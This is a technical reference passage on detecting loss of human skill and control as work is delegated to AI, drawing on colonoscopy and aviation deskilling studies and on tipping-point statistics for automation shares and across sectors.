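Fallback capacity is how well people and institutions could do the work if the AI were withdrawn. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the design and results. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced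 doctors performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before it came into routine use and 648 in the three months afterwards. They found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could account for some of the fall.

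A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
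| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse without AI than they had been at the start. The comment *Long-term learning and not deskilling* likewise calls the results of another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (confidence interval 11% to 47%). Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both studies, although they counted different growths. The Norwegian average also covers every procedure after the AI was removed, so it could hide a dip in which doctors performed worse for a few weeks and then recovered with practice. To look for slowing,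 researchers would need to know how long such a dip lasted.

Evidence from other fields suggests that people lose some skills and not others. Bastani and colleagues found that students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower than a control group on exams without AI. Park and colleagues used this figure to fit their model. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such drop. The students were still learning, so the result is more about failing to build skill than about losing it, but a profession that trains fewer competent newcomers also loses fallback capacity.

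Park and colleagues also report a study in which Casner and Schooler tested airline pilots in simulators after long use of autopilots. The pilots had largely kept their manual skills, but 38% failed basic tasks of situational awareness, such as keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of capability, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. A benefits office that tested only whether staff could still fill in the forms might similarly miss a loss of judgement about difficult claims.

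Recent practice appears to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite tests of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. None of these studies shows a tipping point, because each measures only a change in level.

### A slow stock and the shock it can absorb

Gan and Gan describe unaided skill as a stock that drains and needs refilling:

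next period's skill = q × this period's skill + new practice and training,

where q is the fraction that survives from one period to the next. If 90% survives each month and the amount of practice varies at random, the monthly autocorrelation is 0.9. It would be 0.9 in an office without any AI, because most of this month's skill is last month's, so the high value is no warning in itself.

The warning would have to be a rise in autocorrelation, which is already high and has little room to rise. If staff who lose skill also start practising less, as in the delegation models, that feedback raises the autocorrelation further, until it reaches 1 at the tipping point. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 would mean that the recovery rate had halved. A calculation for this reference, using the usual sampling formula, found that detecting that rise at the 95% level takes about 440 monthly tests, or 37 years,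 before the change and as many after it. Test errors lower the measured autocorrelation, as audit errors do, so a switch to longer and more accurate tests would raise it even if nothing about the staff had changed.

The level of the stock is useful even without any of this, because it limits the size of the shock people could survive. Suppose the office must decide 1,000 claims a week during a long AI outage, loses 10% of its unaided capacity each month, and needs four months before newly trained staff can help. By Gan and Gan's arithmetic, it has to start with capacity for 1,000/0.9³ claims a week, or about 1,370. An office that starts with exactly 1,000 falls short in the second month, whatever training it has promised. The requirement would be lower if working without AI during the outage restored people's skill.

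Better AI can weaken this fallback capacity even in a well-run organisation. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, managers bear the full cost of every missed error and weigh it against the cost of practice. With the weakest automated checker, people and the checker together catch 86.8% of errors, and people alone still catch 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the strongest checker, they catch 99.3% together, but managers see no reason to pay for routine practice, and people alone catch 21.5% when the checker first fails.

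However, a small reserve does not necessarily recover slowly. In the same simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker starts training as soon as the checker fails, and its staff catch 62.6% of errors after five periods and 71.5% after ten. Its fraction of surviving skill never changes, so there is no critical slowing down. A low reserve would indicate that an outage will do harm, while the recovery rate would indicate whether people can regain the skill they have lost.

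### Is it worth testing people without AI?

The same four tests that separated labour share from the share of decisions also separate these measures.

| Test | Override rate | Catch rate on planted errors | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves along the slow direction | weakly, and less as AI improves | yes, if checking is part of the loop | yes, if skill is what slows; only faintly if delegation is |
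| Other noise | AI errors, needless overrides, changes in how people intervene | small number of planted errors | small tests, choice of cases |
| Frequency | daily | weekly | monthly to yearly |
| Stable meaning | changes with each version of the AI | stable if the errors stay equally hard | stable if the test cases stay comparable |

The catch rate on planted errors is the best measure for detecting slowing. But it depends on both attention and skill, which may recover at very different speeds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for human oversight of AI that writes and tests software, proposes measuring the catch rate both during normal work and without AI. If staff caught 17% of planted errors during normal work but 75% in a test without AI, they would still have the skill and would only need to pay attention again. If they caught 17% in both, they would need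 retraining.

If a claim takes 40 minutes to decide unaided and 5 minutes to review, having staff decide 50 of the 1,000 weekly claims without AI would take about 29 extra hours a week, most of a full-time job. Estimates of the share of correct decisions would typically be off by about 6 percentage points using a week's results, and by about 3 using a month's. That is accurate enough to detect a serious decline within months, but not to track fluctuations of about a point in fallback capacity. Mistakes in the test could also harm claimants, unless the office uses old claims whose correct outcome it already knows.

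Part of the cost of fallback capacity comes from practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter and pass an operating test every year. A yearly test can reveal a dangerous loss of skill, but detecting slowing would take decades of results.

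Even in aviation, though, the records have been incomplete. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

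## Can a share between 0 and 100% produce a false warning?

A share between 0 and 100% can produce a false warning because the size of its ordinary fluctuations depends on its level. The delegation share, the override rate, the catch rate and the share of correct unaided decisions are all fractions, and a fraction has little room to move near 0% or 100%. As the AI's share of decisions climbs from 5% to 50%, the variance of that share can grow several times over, giving a false warning even though the office recovers from shocks as fast as before. Between 50% and 95% the variance shrinks again, which may be falsely reassuring. Figures without a named source are calculations for this reference.

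### Sampling error grows towards the middle

Suppose auditors examine n random claims a week and record the share p that the AI effectively decided. Each claim counts as 1 or 0, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent claims therefore has variance

p(1 − p) / n.

With n = 400, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points at p = 5% and 2.5 points at p = 50%, so the variance rises by a factor of 5.3. Halving the recovery rate would only double the variance. Logging every claim doesn't remove the effect if chance still affects which claims go to the AI. The effect can be larger if claims arrive in batches and each batch gets the same treatment, because the claims then vary together. With batches of ten, the share among 400 claims fluctuates as much as it would among 40 independent claims.

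Autocorrelation helps to expose this kind of false warning, because audit errors lower it. If the true share has variance V and autocorrelation ρ,

measured autocorrelation = ρ × V / (V + p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the true share fluctuates by 2 points with an autocorrelation of 0.8. As its level rises from 5% to 50%, the measured variance doubles, but the measured autocorrelation falls from 0.62 to 0.31. Real slowing would raise both. Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, likewise expect variance and autocorrelation to rise together before a true tipping point, provided the random shocks stay the same.

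### A disease that dies out quietly

The clearest published case comes from epidemiology. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020), in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, simulated an infection in a population of 10,000 while social distancing slowly reduced its spread. The disease dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and recovery from small disturbances slows as that threshold approaches. The number of people infected at any moment fluctuated increasingly, as the theory predicts, but the number of new cases per day fluctuated less and less. New cases are a count of separate events, and the variance of such a count is about equal to its mean, so it falls as cases become rarer. *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* notes a related problem, that warning theory assumes figures for people currently infected,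 while health agencies often have only case reports.

Southall and colleagues recovered a rising variance by smoothing the daily counts over 30 days to estimate the underlying rate of infection, although the smoothed figures did not match the true size of the early fluctuations. They also found that the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, identified an approaching elimination almost perfectly. However, for such counts the coefficient of variation is one divided by the square root of the mean, so it rises in any decline, and the simulations used for comparison held the disease at a constant level. Comparing elimination with a decline that involved no slowing would have been a harder test.

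Override rates could mislead in the same way. In the previous section's small model of checking, as AI errors fell from 10% to 2.5%, the override rate fell from 8.9% to 1.5% and the rate at which the catch rate recovered fell from 0.8 to 0.05 per week. Suppose that each week random shocks move the catch rate by about 2 points and staff review 1,000 AI decisions. The variance of the weekly override rate then drops by 80% while recovery slows by a factor of 16. The override rate's autocorrelation rises only from 0.01 to 0.14, which two years of weekly figures could barely distinguish from chance.

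### Less room near the limits

A share can also lose variance as it nears 100%, even without sampling error. Statisticians often describe a share p by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 2.9 at 95% and has no upper or lower limit. Suppose changes in workload, staffing and trust make the log-odds fluctuate with a constant standard deviation of 0.3, so the ratio of AI to human decisions typically moves by up to about a third. A small change in log-odds moves the share by p(1 − p) times as much. The share's standard deviation is therefore 7.5 percentage points at 50% and 1.4 points at 95%, which makes its variance 28 times smaller at 95%.

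Huang and Vishnoi's noisy model of reliance on AI makes this assumption, since it multiplies random changes in reliance by p(1 − p). The smaller fluctuations near 0 and 100% could hide real slowing. If recovery became four times slower as the share rose from 50% to 95%, the fluctuations in log-odds would double to 0.6, but the share would fluctuate by only about 3.4 points, less than half as much as before. A manager watching the weekly figures would conclude that the new way of working had settled down.

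Fluctuations can also shrink because a system recovers faster, but faster recovery doesn't necessarily make it safe. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which the well around the stable state becomes narrower and steeper. Variance and autocorrelation both fall, yet a jump to another state becomes more likely. For example, an office might correct every deviation from 90% automation within days, yet have so few trained staff left that it couldn't correct a slightly larger one. Autocorrelation can distinguish faster recovery from squeezing, since squeezing alone leaves it about the same.

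Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, doesn't solve the problem for shares. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* uses this measure to compare plankton samples from different places, because variance often depends on the mean. But suppose the office audits 400 claims a week, and the AI's share rises from 50% to 95% while the human share falls from 50% to 5%. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.05 to 0.01 for the AI's share and rises from 0.05 to 0.22 for the human share. Whether the office gets a warning would depend on which share it plotted.

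### Ordinary adoption

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the midpoint and slowly again near saturation. The simplest such curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where k is the speed of adoption and t₀ the time of the midpoint. Its slope is k·p(1 − p), so an event that delays adoption by a short time δ lowers the share by k·p(1 − p)·δ. These deviations grow until the midpoint and then shrink, though the curve contains no tipping point. With k = 1 per year and delays or advances of typically one month, the share deviates by 0.4 points at 5% and by 2.1 points at 50%. Subtracting a smooth trend, which removed the false signals in Jäger and Füllsack's simulated growth curves, doesn't help here, because these deviations remain after the subtraction.

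Autocorrelation doesn't reliably expose this false warning. Suppose the timing shifts have a monthly autocorrelation of 0.8 and auditors again check 400 claims per reading. When the share is 5%, the record is mostly sampling error, and its autocorrelation is 0.09. At 50%, the persistent deviations make up much more of the record, and its autocorrelation is 0.33. The variance also rises eightfold between 5% and 50%, so both indicators point to a tipping point that doesn't exist.

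Even variance that rises ever faster can be a false warning. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) uses steepening as a test, since a signal that climbs in a straight line gives no reason to expect a transition soon. In its simulations of 40 networks, the raw variance across nodes and the coefficient of variation were unreliable, but variance measured against a baseline steepened before the tipping point in most networks. On the S-shaped curve, however, sampling variance also steepens until the share reaches 21%, and variance caused by shifts in timing does so until 28%. The test is therefore weakest in the early years of automation, when a warning would be most useful.

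### Two studies of electric cars

These effects are relevant to the closest real example of slowing in an adoption share. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, examined which adverts people viewed on a UK car-selling website from 2018 to July 2023. The share of views going to electric cars was small but growing. After subtracting a smooth trend, they found that the variance and autocorrelation had risen, which they interpret as the dominance of petrol and diesel cars becoming less stable.

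In the published peer review, a referee asked whether the limit at zero might distort the estimates. Boulton and colleagues answered that the share never fell below 0.3%, so the limit had no effect. But the limit can make a share's fluctuations smaller even when the share stays above zero. Electric cars' share of enquiries on the same website rose from 0.9% in 2019 to 7% in 2023. If the share of views rose by a similar factor, and its fluctuations in log-odds stayed the same size, its variance would have grown about 50-fold with no loss of resilience.

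Boulton and colleagues' significance test wouldn't catch this. It shuffles the deviations from the trend 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled records show as strong a rise. Shuffling spreads large and small deviations evenly over the years, so a rise in variance that comes purely from a higher level will look significant. Better evidence comes from five sudden spikes in interest, most of them caused by government announcements or fuel prices. They timed how long each spike took to lose three quarters of its height, a measure that doesn't depend on how high the spike was. That time grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022. They acknowledge that five spikes are too few for a significance test, but changes in level can't easily explain the result.

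Mercure and colleagues applied the same indicators to the market share of combustion cars before 2020. Variance and autocorrelation rose in Europe and China, where that share then fell abruptly, but showed no consistent trend in the US, where it didn't. The share starts near 100%, so it can fluctuate more as it declines. Going from 99% to 97% would nearly triple the sampling variance and multiply the variance from log-odds fluctuations of constant size by almost nine. The US result would be evidence against this explanation only if the combustion share had already fallen as far there before 2020 as in the other two markets. Repeating the analysis on log-odds would show how much of the signal remains.

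### Choosing a scale

A transformation multiplies the variance by the square of its own slope, at least for small fluctuations. The slope of the log-odds is 1/(p(1 − p)), so sampling variance becomes

p(1 − p)/n × 1/(p(1 − p))² = 1/(n·p(1 − p)).

This reverses the bias, because the variance is now smallest at 50% and largest near the limits. Taking the arcsine of the square root of p instead keeps the sampling variance near 1/(4n) at all but the most extreme levels, because the slope of that function is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). The table gives the factor by which variance changes when a share rises from 5% to 50% and the recovery rate stays the same. On a suitable scale, this factor would be 1.

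| Scale | Sampling error only | Steady log-odds fluctuations, or timing shifts on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 5.3 | 28 |
| Arcsine square root | 1 | 5.3 |
| Log-odds | 0.19 | 1 |

Real records contain both kinds of fluctuation, so no single scale is right. Log-odds also fail when a count is zero. If people decide 1% of claims and auditors check 100 claims a week, 37% of the weekly samples will contain no human decisions, and their log-odds will be infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to each count, but then going from zero human decisions to one changes the log-odds by 1.1, and the analysis mostly measures the effect of the fix.

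A transformation can even remove a true warning. In the model where somebody always tries the AI, the recovery rate of delegation falls from 0.458 to 0.045 as the level of delegation rises from 2.1% to 8%. If shocks stay the same size, the variance of delegation therefore grows tenfold. On the log-odds scale, the variance instead falls by about a fifth, because p(1 − p) grows by a factor of 3.6 and the transformation divides the growth in variance by 3.6², or about 13. The recovery rate is the same on any smooth scale, and the autocorrelation of small fluctuations rises from 0.632 to 0.956 on both scales.

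A better method is to model sampling and dynamics separately, treating each week's count as a random draw from the office's true share, which drifts and recovers. A rough version needs only the correlations between readings one week apart and two weeks apart. Sampling error multiplies both by the same factor, so dividing the second by the first cancels it. In the earlier example at 50%, the correlations are 0.31 and 0.25, and their ratio is the true 0.8. But with 113 weeks of data, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.09, and the ratio could easily come out at 0.5 or above 1.

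Shuffling can also measure the sampling variance if analysts shuffle individual observations before averaging them. Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, study maps in which each cell either has vegetation or doesn't. Shuffling the cells doesn't change the map's variance, so they suggest averaging blocks of cells in both the real and shuffled maps before comparing variances. An office could treat each week as a block, shuffle individual claims among the weeks of a single quarter, and recalculate the weekly shares. Any variance in the real weekly shares beyond that in the shuffled ones must come from something other than independent chance. Shuffling within a quarter rather than across the whole record keeps the slow change in level out of the comparison.

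### Shares that must add up to 100%

Further errors appear when an office divides its work into more than two categories. Suppose the AI decides 600 claims a week alone, and staff decide 200 with its help and 200 without it. If the AI then receives many more routine claims, both staff shares fall, although staff decide as many claims as before.

If one share rises, the others together must fall by the same amount, so a share's covariances with the others add up to minus its own variance, and at least one of them must be negative. If the three volumes above vary independently, each by the same percentage, the AI's share has a correlation of −0.72 with each of the other two shares. An analyst might read this as AI displacing staff even though no claim has moved from one to the other. Methods that look for sectors whose automation shares start moving together would pick up these correlations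 too if those shares are parts of one total.

Fossil records raise the same difficulty. In *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries*, Pálinkás and Hufnagel (2021) use each species' percentage share of samples from before ecological collapses. They report that the number of species rises before a collapse while the relative abundance of species falls. The second finding follows partly from the first, because the average share of the species present is always 100% divided by their number.

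The statistician John Aitchison developed compositional data analysis for this situation. It replaces shares with the logarithms of their ratios, which are log-odds when there are only two categories. The ratio of assisted to unassisted staff decisions is 1 before and after the flood of routine claims, whatever the AI's total. Correlations between log-ratios can still mislead, however. If two log-ratios have the same denominator, chance changes in that denominator move both in the same direction, and independent volumes that vary equally produce a correlation of 0.5. Aitchison's approach therefore measures how much each ratio varies. If a ratio hardly varies, the two kinds of work rise and fall together.

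### When the AI makes more and smaller decisions

No transformation can correct for a change in what the total counts. If an update starts logging each AI decision as 20 steps, the human share drops suddenly, which is easy to notice, but gradual growth is harder to detect. Suppose staff keep deciding 200 claims a week while the number of small automated decisions doubles every year. The AI's share then follows the S-shaped curve exactly, rising from 5% to 50% in a little over four years and to 95% in another four. Its variance rises and falls accordingly. On the log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, which looks like textbook adoption even though staff haven't delegated any decisions.

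A larger total can also create a false rise in autocorrelation. In the example with a true autocorrelation of 0.8, checking 1,600 independent claims a week instead of 400 raises the measured value at a 50% share from 0.31 to 0.58, because sampling error lowers it less. Variance falls at the same time, unlike in real slowing. Logging 20 steps per claim has no such effect if all 20 go the same way, because they then give no more information than one step.

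### Checking an automation share

An office that sees a rise in variance or autocorrelation could work through these steps before treating it as a warning.

1. Plot the human and AI counts separately. If the human count is steady and only the AI count grows, go back to a fixed list of decision types.
2. Calculate p(1 − p)/n for each period, using the number of independent cases for n, and compare its trend with that of the measured variance.
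3. Repeat the analysis on log-odds. If the variance rises on one scale and falls on the other, disregard it and rely on autocorrelation corrected for sampling error.
4. Simulate at least 1,000 records with the same levels, sample sizes and timing shifts as the real one but a constant recovery rate. The fraction that show as strong a rise is the false-alarm rate.
5. Simulate again with a falling recovery rate to see how often the method would detect real slowing. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating both rates for the data at hand, and reports that common indicators with a 5% false-alarm rate often detect only 5% of true cases. An indicator that does no better than that isn't worth watching.
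6. Find shocks with known dates, such as AI outages, and time how long each takes to lose half of its initial effect. If those times aren't getting longer, the case for slowing is weak whatever the variance does.

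## Does averaging across sectors hide local tipping?

Averaging hides local tipping when sectors tip at different times, but it can show an approaching tipping point better than any single sector when they tip together. Labour share and national adoption rates average over banks, hospitals, farms and factories, so a smooth national curve could hide many abrupt local losses. Figures without a named source are again calculations for this reference.

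### One hundred sectors

Suppose a society has 100 sectors of equal size, and AI capability ranges from 0 to 100. Sector 1 tips when capability reaches 1, sector 2 when it reaches 2, and so on. Before a sector tips, people effectively make all its decisions, and afterwards AI does. A sector returns to people only if capability falls more than 30 points below the level at which the sector tipped. The 30 points are arbitrary, but the model by Frigerio and colleagues had a gap of this kind.

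Each sector collapses abruptly, but the average human share falls only one point at a time, from 100% to 99% to 98%. If capability rises by ten points a year, the national average falls in an almost straight line over ten years. Noise of about half a point, the ordinary variation in labour share, would blur even the individual steps.

The average doesn't slow down either. Let each point of capability correspond to 0.01 in the driving condition L of the fold equation. Some sector is always one point from tipping, another two points away, another three, and when one tips, the next takes its place. If tipped sectors hardly fluctuate, the system would even appear to be getting steadier. The variance of the average falls by 31% while the first 50 sectors tip, because fewer sectors are left that can fluctuate.

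Now let a single sector slow down while the other 99 stay as they are, and suppose that separate shocks hit each sector. If v is the usual variance of one sector, the average has a variance of v/100. When one sector's recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, its own variance rises tenfold and the variance of the average becomes

(99v + 10v) / 100² = 0.0109v,

which is a rise of 9%. By the criterion used earlier for the office, an analyst would need about 4,100 independent readings before the change and as many after it to tell this rise from chance. That is almost 80 years of weekly figures on each side. In the sector itself, 12 independent readings would do, although a sector that recovers slowly takes much longer than 12 weeks to supply them. Autocorrelation is diluted in much the same way. It rises from 0.37 to 0.90 in the sector and from 0.37 to 0.42 in the average.

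### When the same shock hits everyone

Many sectors may buy AI from the same few suppliers, so an outage can disturb all of them at once. Such shared shocks make a single slowing sector even harder to detect in the average, because averaging cancels fluctuations that differ between sectors and keeps those they have in common. If all shocks are shared, the 99 healthy sectors fluctuate together and obscure the slow one, which raises the variance of the average by only 1.7%.

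Shared shocks make a slowdown easier to detect in the average when all sectors slow down at the same time. Suppose a tenth of each sector's variance comes from shared shocks and the rest from local noise, such as audit errors. If every sector responds more and more slowly to the shared shocks until that part of the variance has grown tenfold, a single sector's total variance nearly doubles. The variance of the average grows ninefold, because averaging has removed most of the local noise.

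A large shared shock can also tip several sectors together before any of them reaches its own tipping point. The boundary lies 2√|L| below the stable state, so a push of 0.5 tips every sector within six points of its tipping point, and the average drops by six points at once.

### Links between sectors

Sectors can also push one another. If an insurer's staff can no longer assess claims, the courts that hear disputes about those claims lose expert witnesses, and may lean more on AI themselves. Let each tipped sector put as much pressure on all the others as c extra points of capability would. Once m sectors have tipped, the next one follows when capability K plus cm reaches m + 1, so

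K = 1 + m(1 − c).

With c = 0, one sector tips per point of capability. With c = 0.5, two sectors tip per point, and all 100 have tipped by the time capability reaches 50.5. With c = 0.9, all 100 have tipped by 10.9. At c = 1, the first sector to tip causes the other 99 to tip too, so society as a whole has a tipping point. The result depends on how large the push from one tipped sector is relative to the gap between one threshold and the next.

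Physicists know this result from magnets. *Disorder-Induced Critical Phenomena in Hysteresis* finds that a wide spread of thresholds produces small avalanches and a smooth curve, while a narrow spread produces a jump. *Theory of collective opinion shifts* (Michard and Bouchaud, 2005) applies the same model to people choosing between two options, each weighing a private leaning, public information and what others are doing. Opinion changes smoothly if imitation is weak and jumps if imitation exceeds a critical strength. That strength is proportional to the spread of private leanings, so a more diverse population is harder to tip as a whole.

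Researchers looked for imitation in falling birth rates, the spread of mobile phones and the end of applause in concert halls. Without imitation, if countries differed only in how diverse their people were, a change that took half as long would be twice as fast at its peak. Near the critical strength of imitation, the model predicts a peak only about 1.6 times as fast. Peak speed is proportional to duration to the power −κ, where κ is 1 without imitation and 2/3 near the critical strength. The data gave κ values of 0.62 for births, 0.71 for phones and 0.64 for applause, and some audiences stopped clapping all at once. The points scatter a good deal, and a fourth dataset, on crime in US states, varied too little to test the prediction. A similar comparison of countries could show whether imitation speeds up delegation to AI, but only after most of the delegation has happened.

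The arrangement of links matters as well as their strength. In *Modular tipping points*, Reisinger, Adam and colleagues (2023) simulated 4,000 networks of units that align with their neighbours. Networks with well-separated clusters tipped in cascades, one cluster after another, while networks without them tipped more or less all at once. They warn that an average can misrepresent how the transition happens in clustered networks.

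Strong links also restore the slowing signal. Suppose 100 identical sectors would each recover at a rate of 1 on their own, and links feed a fraction g of the average deviation back into every sector. Differences between sectors still die away at a rate of 1, but the average recovers at 1 − g. When g reaches 0.9, the variance of the average is ten times what it was without links, while the variance of any single sector is only 9% higher. These are the same two figures as for the lone unlinked sector, but swapped. Here the average slows down, and someone who watched a single sector would miss the warning.

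### Averaging first or averaging last

An analyst with data on all 100 sectors can average them first and then calculate the variance, or calculate each sector's variance and average the results.

| What happens | Variance of the average | Average of the sectors' variances | Variance within a slowing sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unlinked sector slows, separate shocks | +9% | +9% | tenfold |
| One unlinked sector slows, shared shocks | +1.7% | +9% | tenfold |
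| All unlinked sectors slow together | tenfold | tenfold | tenfold |
| Links slow the average of all sectors | tenfold | +9% | +9% |

Both methods show a 9% rise in variance in the top row, but the rise is easier to detect by averaging the sectors' variances than by taking the variance of their average. Errors in the 100 separate estimates largely cancel, so an analyst needs about 55 independent readings before and after the change, instead of 4,100. This advantage doesn't extend to autocorrelation. The mean of the sectors' autocorrelations rises only from 0.368 to 0.373 because every sector counts equally, whereas the slow sector has ten times the weight of any other in the autocorrelation of the average.

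Looking at every sector separately would reveal the tenfold rise at once. With 50 independent readings before and after, chance practically never produces a rise that large, but about one stable sector in a hundred would show a doubling by luck. Someone who followed 100 sectors and reacted to every doubling would usually get at least one false alarm. Following both the separate sectors and their average covers the cases in the top and bottom rows of the table but produces more false alarms.

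When the record is short, a third option is to measure the variance across sectors at a single moment. Permanent differences between sectors dominate this variance. If human shares typically differ by 20 points from sector to sector and fluctuate by 2 points within each, a tenfold rise in one sector's variance raises the variance across sectors by only 0.1%. Subtracting each sector's normal level first makes the increase 9%. This correction made variance more reliable in the simulations of *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*. The correction requires a record from a period when every sector was still healthy, and even then, a 9% increase is far too small to notice in one snapshot. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) describes the same weakness in maps, where standard spatial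 indicators work poorly if a small region tips while its surroundings stay stable.

### Landscapes that change piece by piece

Ecologists have studied this problem for two decades, using patches of land or water instead of sectors. In *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, Van Nes and Scheffer (2005) ran three ecosystem models on a row of patches that differed in conditions such as soil fertility.

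| Arrangement | Response of the whole | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange between patches | gradual, from many small shifts at different times | always present |
| Exchange, conditions scattered at random | still abrupt | hardly reduced |
| Exchange, conditions changing smoothly along the row | gradual | much smaller |

The row without exchange behaves like the 100 unlinked sectors. The other two rows show that exchange alone doesn't determine the outcome. In the random arrangement, fragile and robust patches are neighbours. Along a smooth gradient, the first patch to shift makes the next one shift too, because it is only slightly more robust, and the change travels down the row. Whether fragile sectors deal mainly with other fragile sectors could therefore matter for human influence too.

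Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2022), in *Fragmented tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, put the two-state equation from the beginning of this reference on a line from −1 to 1:

∂y/∂t = 0.01 ∂²y/∂x² + y − y³ + ½cos(πx) + μ.

Here x is the position on the line and y the state at that position. The term with 0.01 represents exchange between neighbouring places, which evens out their differences. The cosine makes the centre more robust than the ends, and μ is the driving condition that all places share. Without exchange, the ends would leave the upper state once μ fell to 0.115 and the centre only at −0.885. With exchange, part of the line can stably remain in the upper state while the rest is in the lower. Crossing a tipping point can then move one part to the lower state while another stays in the upper. Bastiaansen and his co-authors point out that critical slowing down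 may be visible only in the part about to change, not in the global response.

Mixed states are also easier to reverse. The boundary between the two parts can move back step by step when conditions improve, because the intact part helps its neighbours recover. But if exchange is strong relative to the size of the system, mixed states disappear and the whole system tips at once. The layout can also make a difference in only one direction. In one model of a shallow lake, clear water turned turbid all at once but cleared again in stages.

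Damage can spread while the healthy state is still stable. In *Gradual regime shifts in spatially extended ecosystems*, Bel, Hagberg and Meron (2012) model the health of a landscape under a condition λ, where lower values are worse. The healthy state exists down to λ = −1.21, but below −1.076 a damaged patch of more than minimal size grows until it covers everything. They conclude that indicators based on closeness to the tipping point are ineffective for such gradual shifts. This seems too strong for their own equation, in which the healthy state's recovery rate falls from 4.84 at λ = 0 to 1.08 where patches begin to spread. Their criticism applies fully to the two-state equation above, without the cosine, because the rate falls only from 3 to 2 before spreading begins.

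They recommend tracking the average state, the share of the area that is still healthy, and how connected the healthy areas remain. These measures record a shift that is already under way, but they can still be useful if the shift takes years.

Some landscapes may avoid the collapse altogether. In *Evasion of tipping in complex systems through spatial pattern formation*, Rietkerk, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2021) argue that the stripes and spots of vegetation in dry regions, which ecologists had read as a sign of approaching collapse, can be a sign of resilience. Plants help water soak into the soil around them and draw it away from places farther off. As rain decreases, vegetation contracts into patches that survive with less rain than an even cover would need. In their example, this happens if water spreads more than 4.4 times as fast as plants do, and they use 500 as a realistic ratio.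 Satellite images support the theory, because they show patterns with different spacing side by side, each unchanged in spacing for decades. Rietkerk and colleagues add that some spatially extended systems still tip.

For human influence to work the same way, a loss in one place would have to strengthen people elsewhere. This might happen if experienced caseworkers left an automated office and joined another agency. None of the delegation models described earlier includes such an effect, so evasion is only a possibility here.

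### Snapping and sagging

In *Reconciling global tipping point theories*, Dearing, Thompson and colleagues (2025) compare ecosystems with magnets, which researchers can switch back and forth in a laboratory. Magnets are made up of domains, regions whose atoms all point the same way. A magnet with a single domain resists a reversed field and then flips all at once, while a magnet with many domains flips one domain after another in small jumps. In Rothamsted Research's *Why some ecosystems collapse suddenly and others don't* (2025), one of the team similarly distinguishes systems that collapse suddenly from those that decline gradually.

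Dearing and his co-authors expect large, varied systems to decline gradually, and consider classic early warnings less likely there. In simulated magnets, weakly linked domains slow down before strongly linked ones and before the whole magnet. Applying this result to ecosystems is an analogy, and applying it to societies stretches the analogy further. Because managing a system usually simplifies it, they also hypothesise that an intensively farmed landscape would collapse more abruptly in a drought than the mixed landscape it replaced. By the same reasoning, if every sector bought the same AI system and reorganised its work in the same way, the sectors' thresholds would move closer together, and a society that would have declined gradually might collapse abruptly.

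### Many hidden jumps or none

A smooth national curve could mean that each sector has tipped and won't easily return, or that nothing has tipped and people have simply handed over a little more work each year. Ecological evidence gives reason not to assume the first. Dearing and colleagues cite reviews of large databases that rarely found thresholds, and studies of lakes that recovered as pollution fell, without hysteresis.

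Data on individual sectors provide limited evidence of local tipping. A split between sectors with almost full human control and sectors with almost none could equally well come from jumps hidden by the average or from sectors that adopted AI quickly, at different times, and could reverse course at any time. In Michard and Bouchaud's model, people who don't imitate each other behave in this second way. Each switches abruptly at a personal threshold and switches back at the same one.

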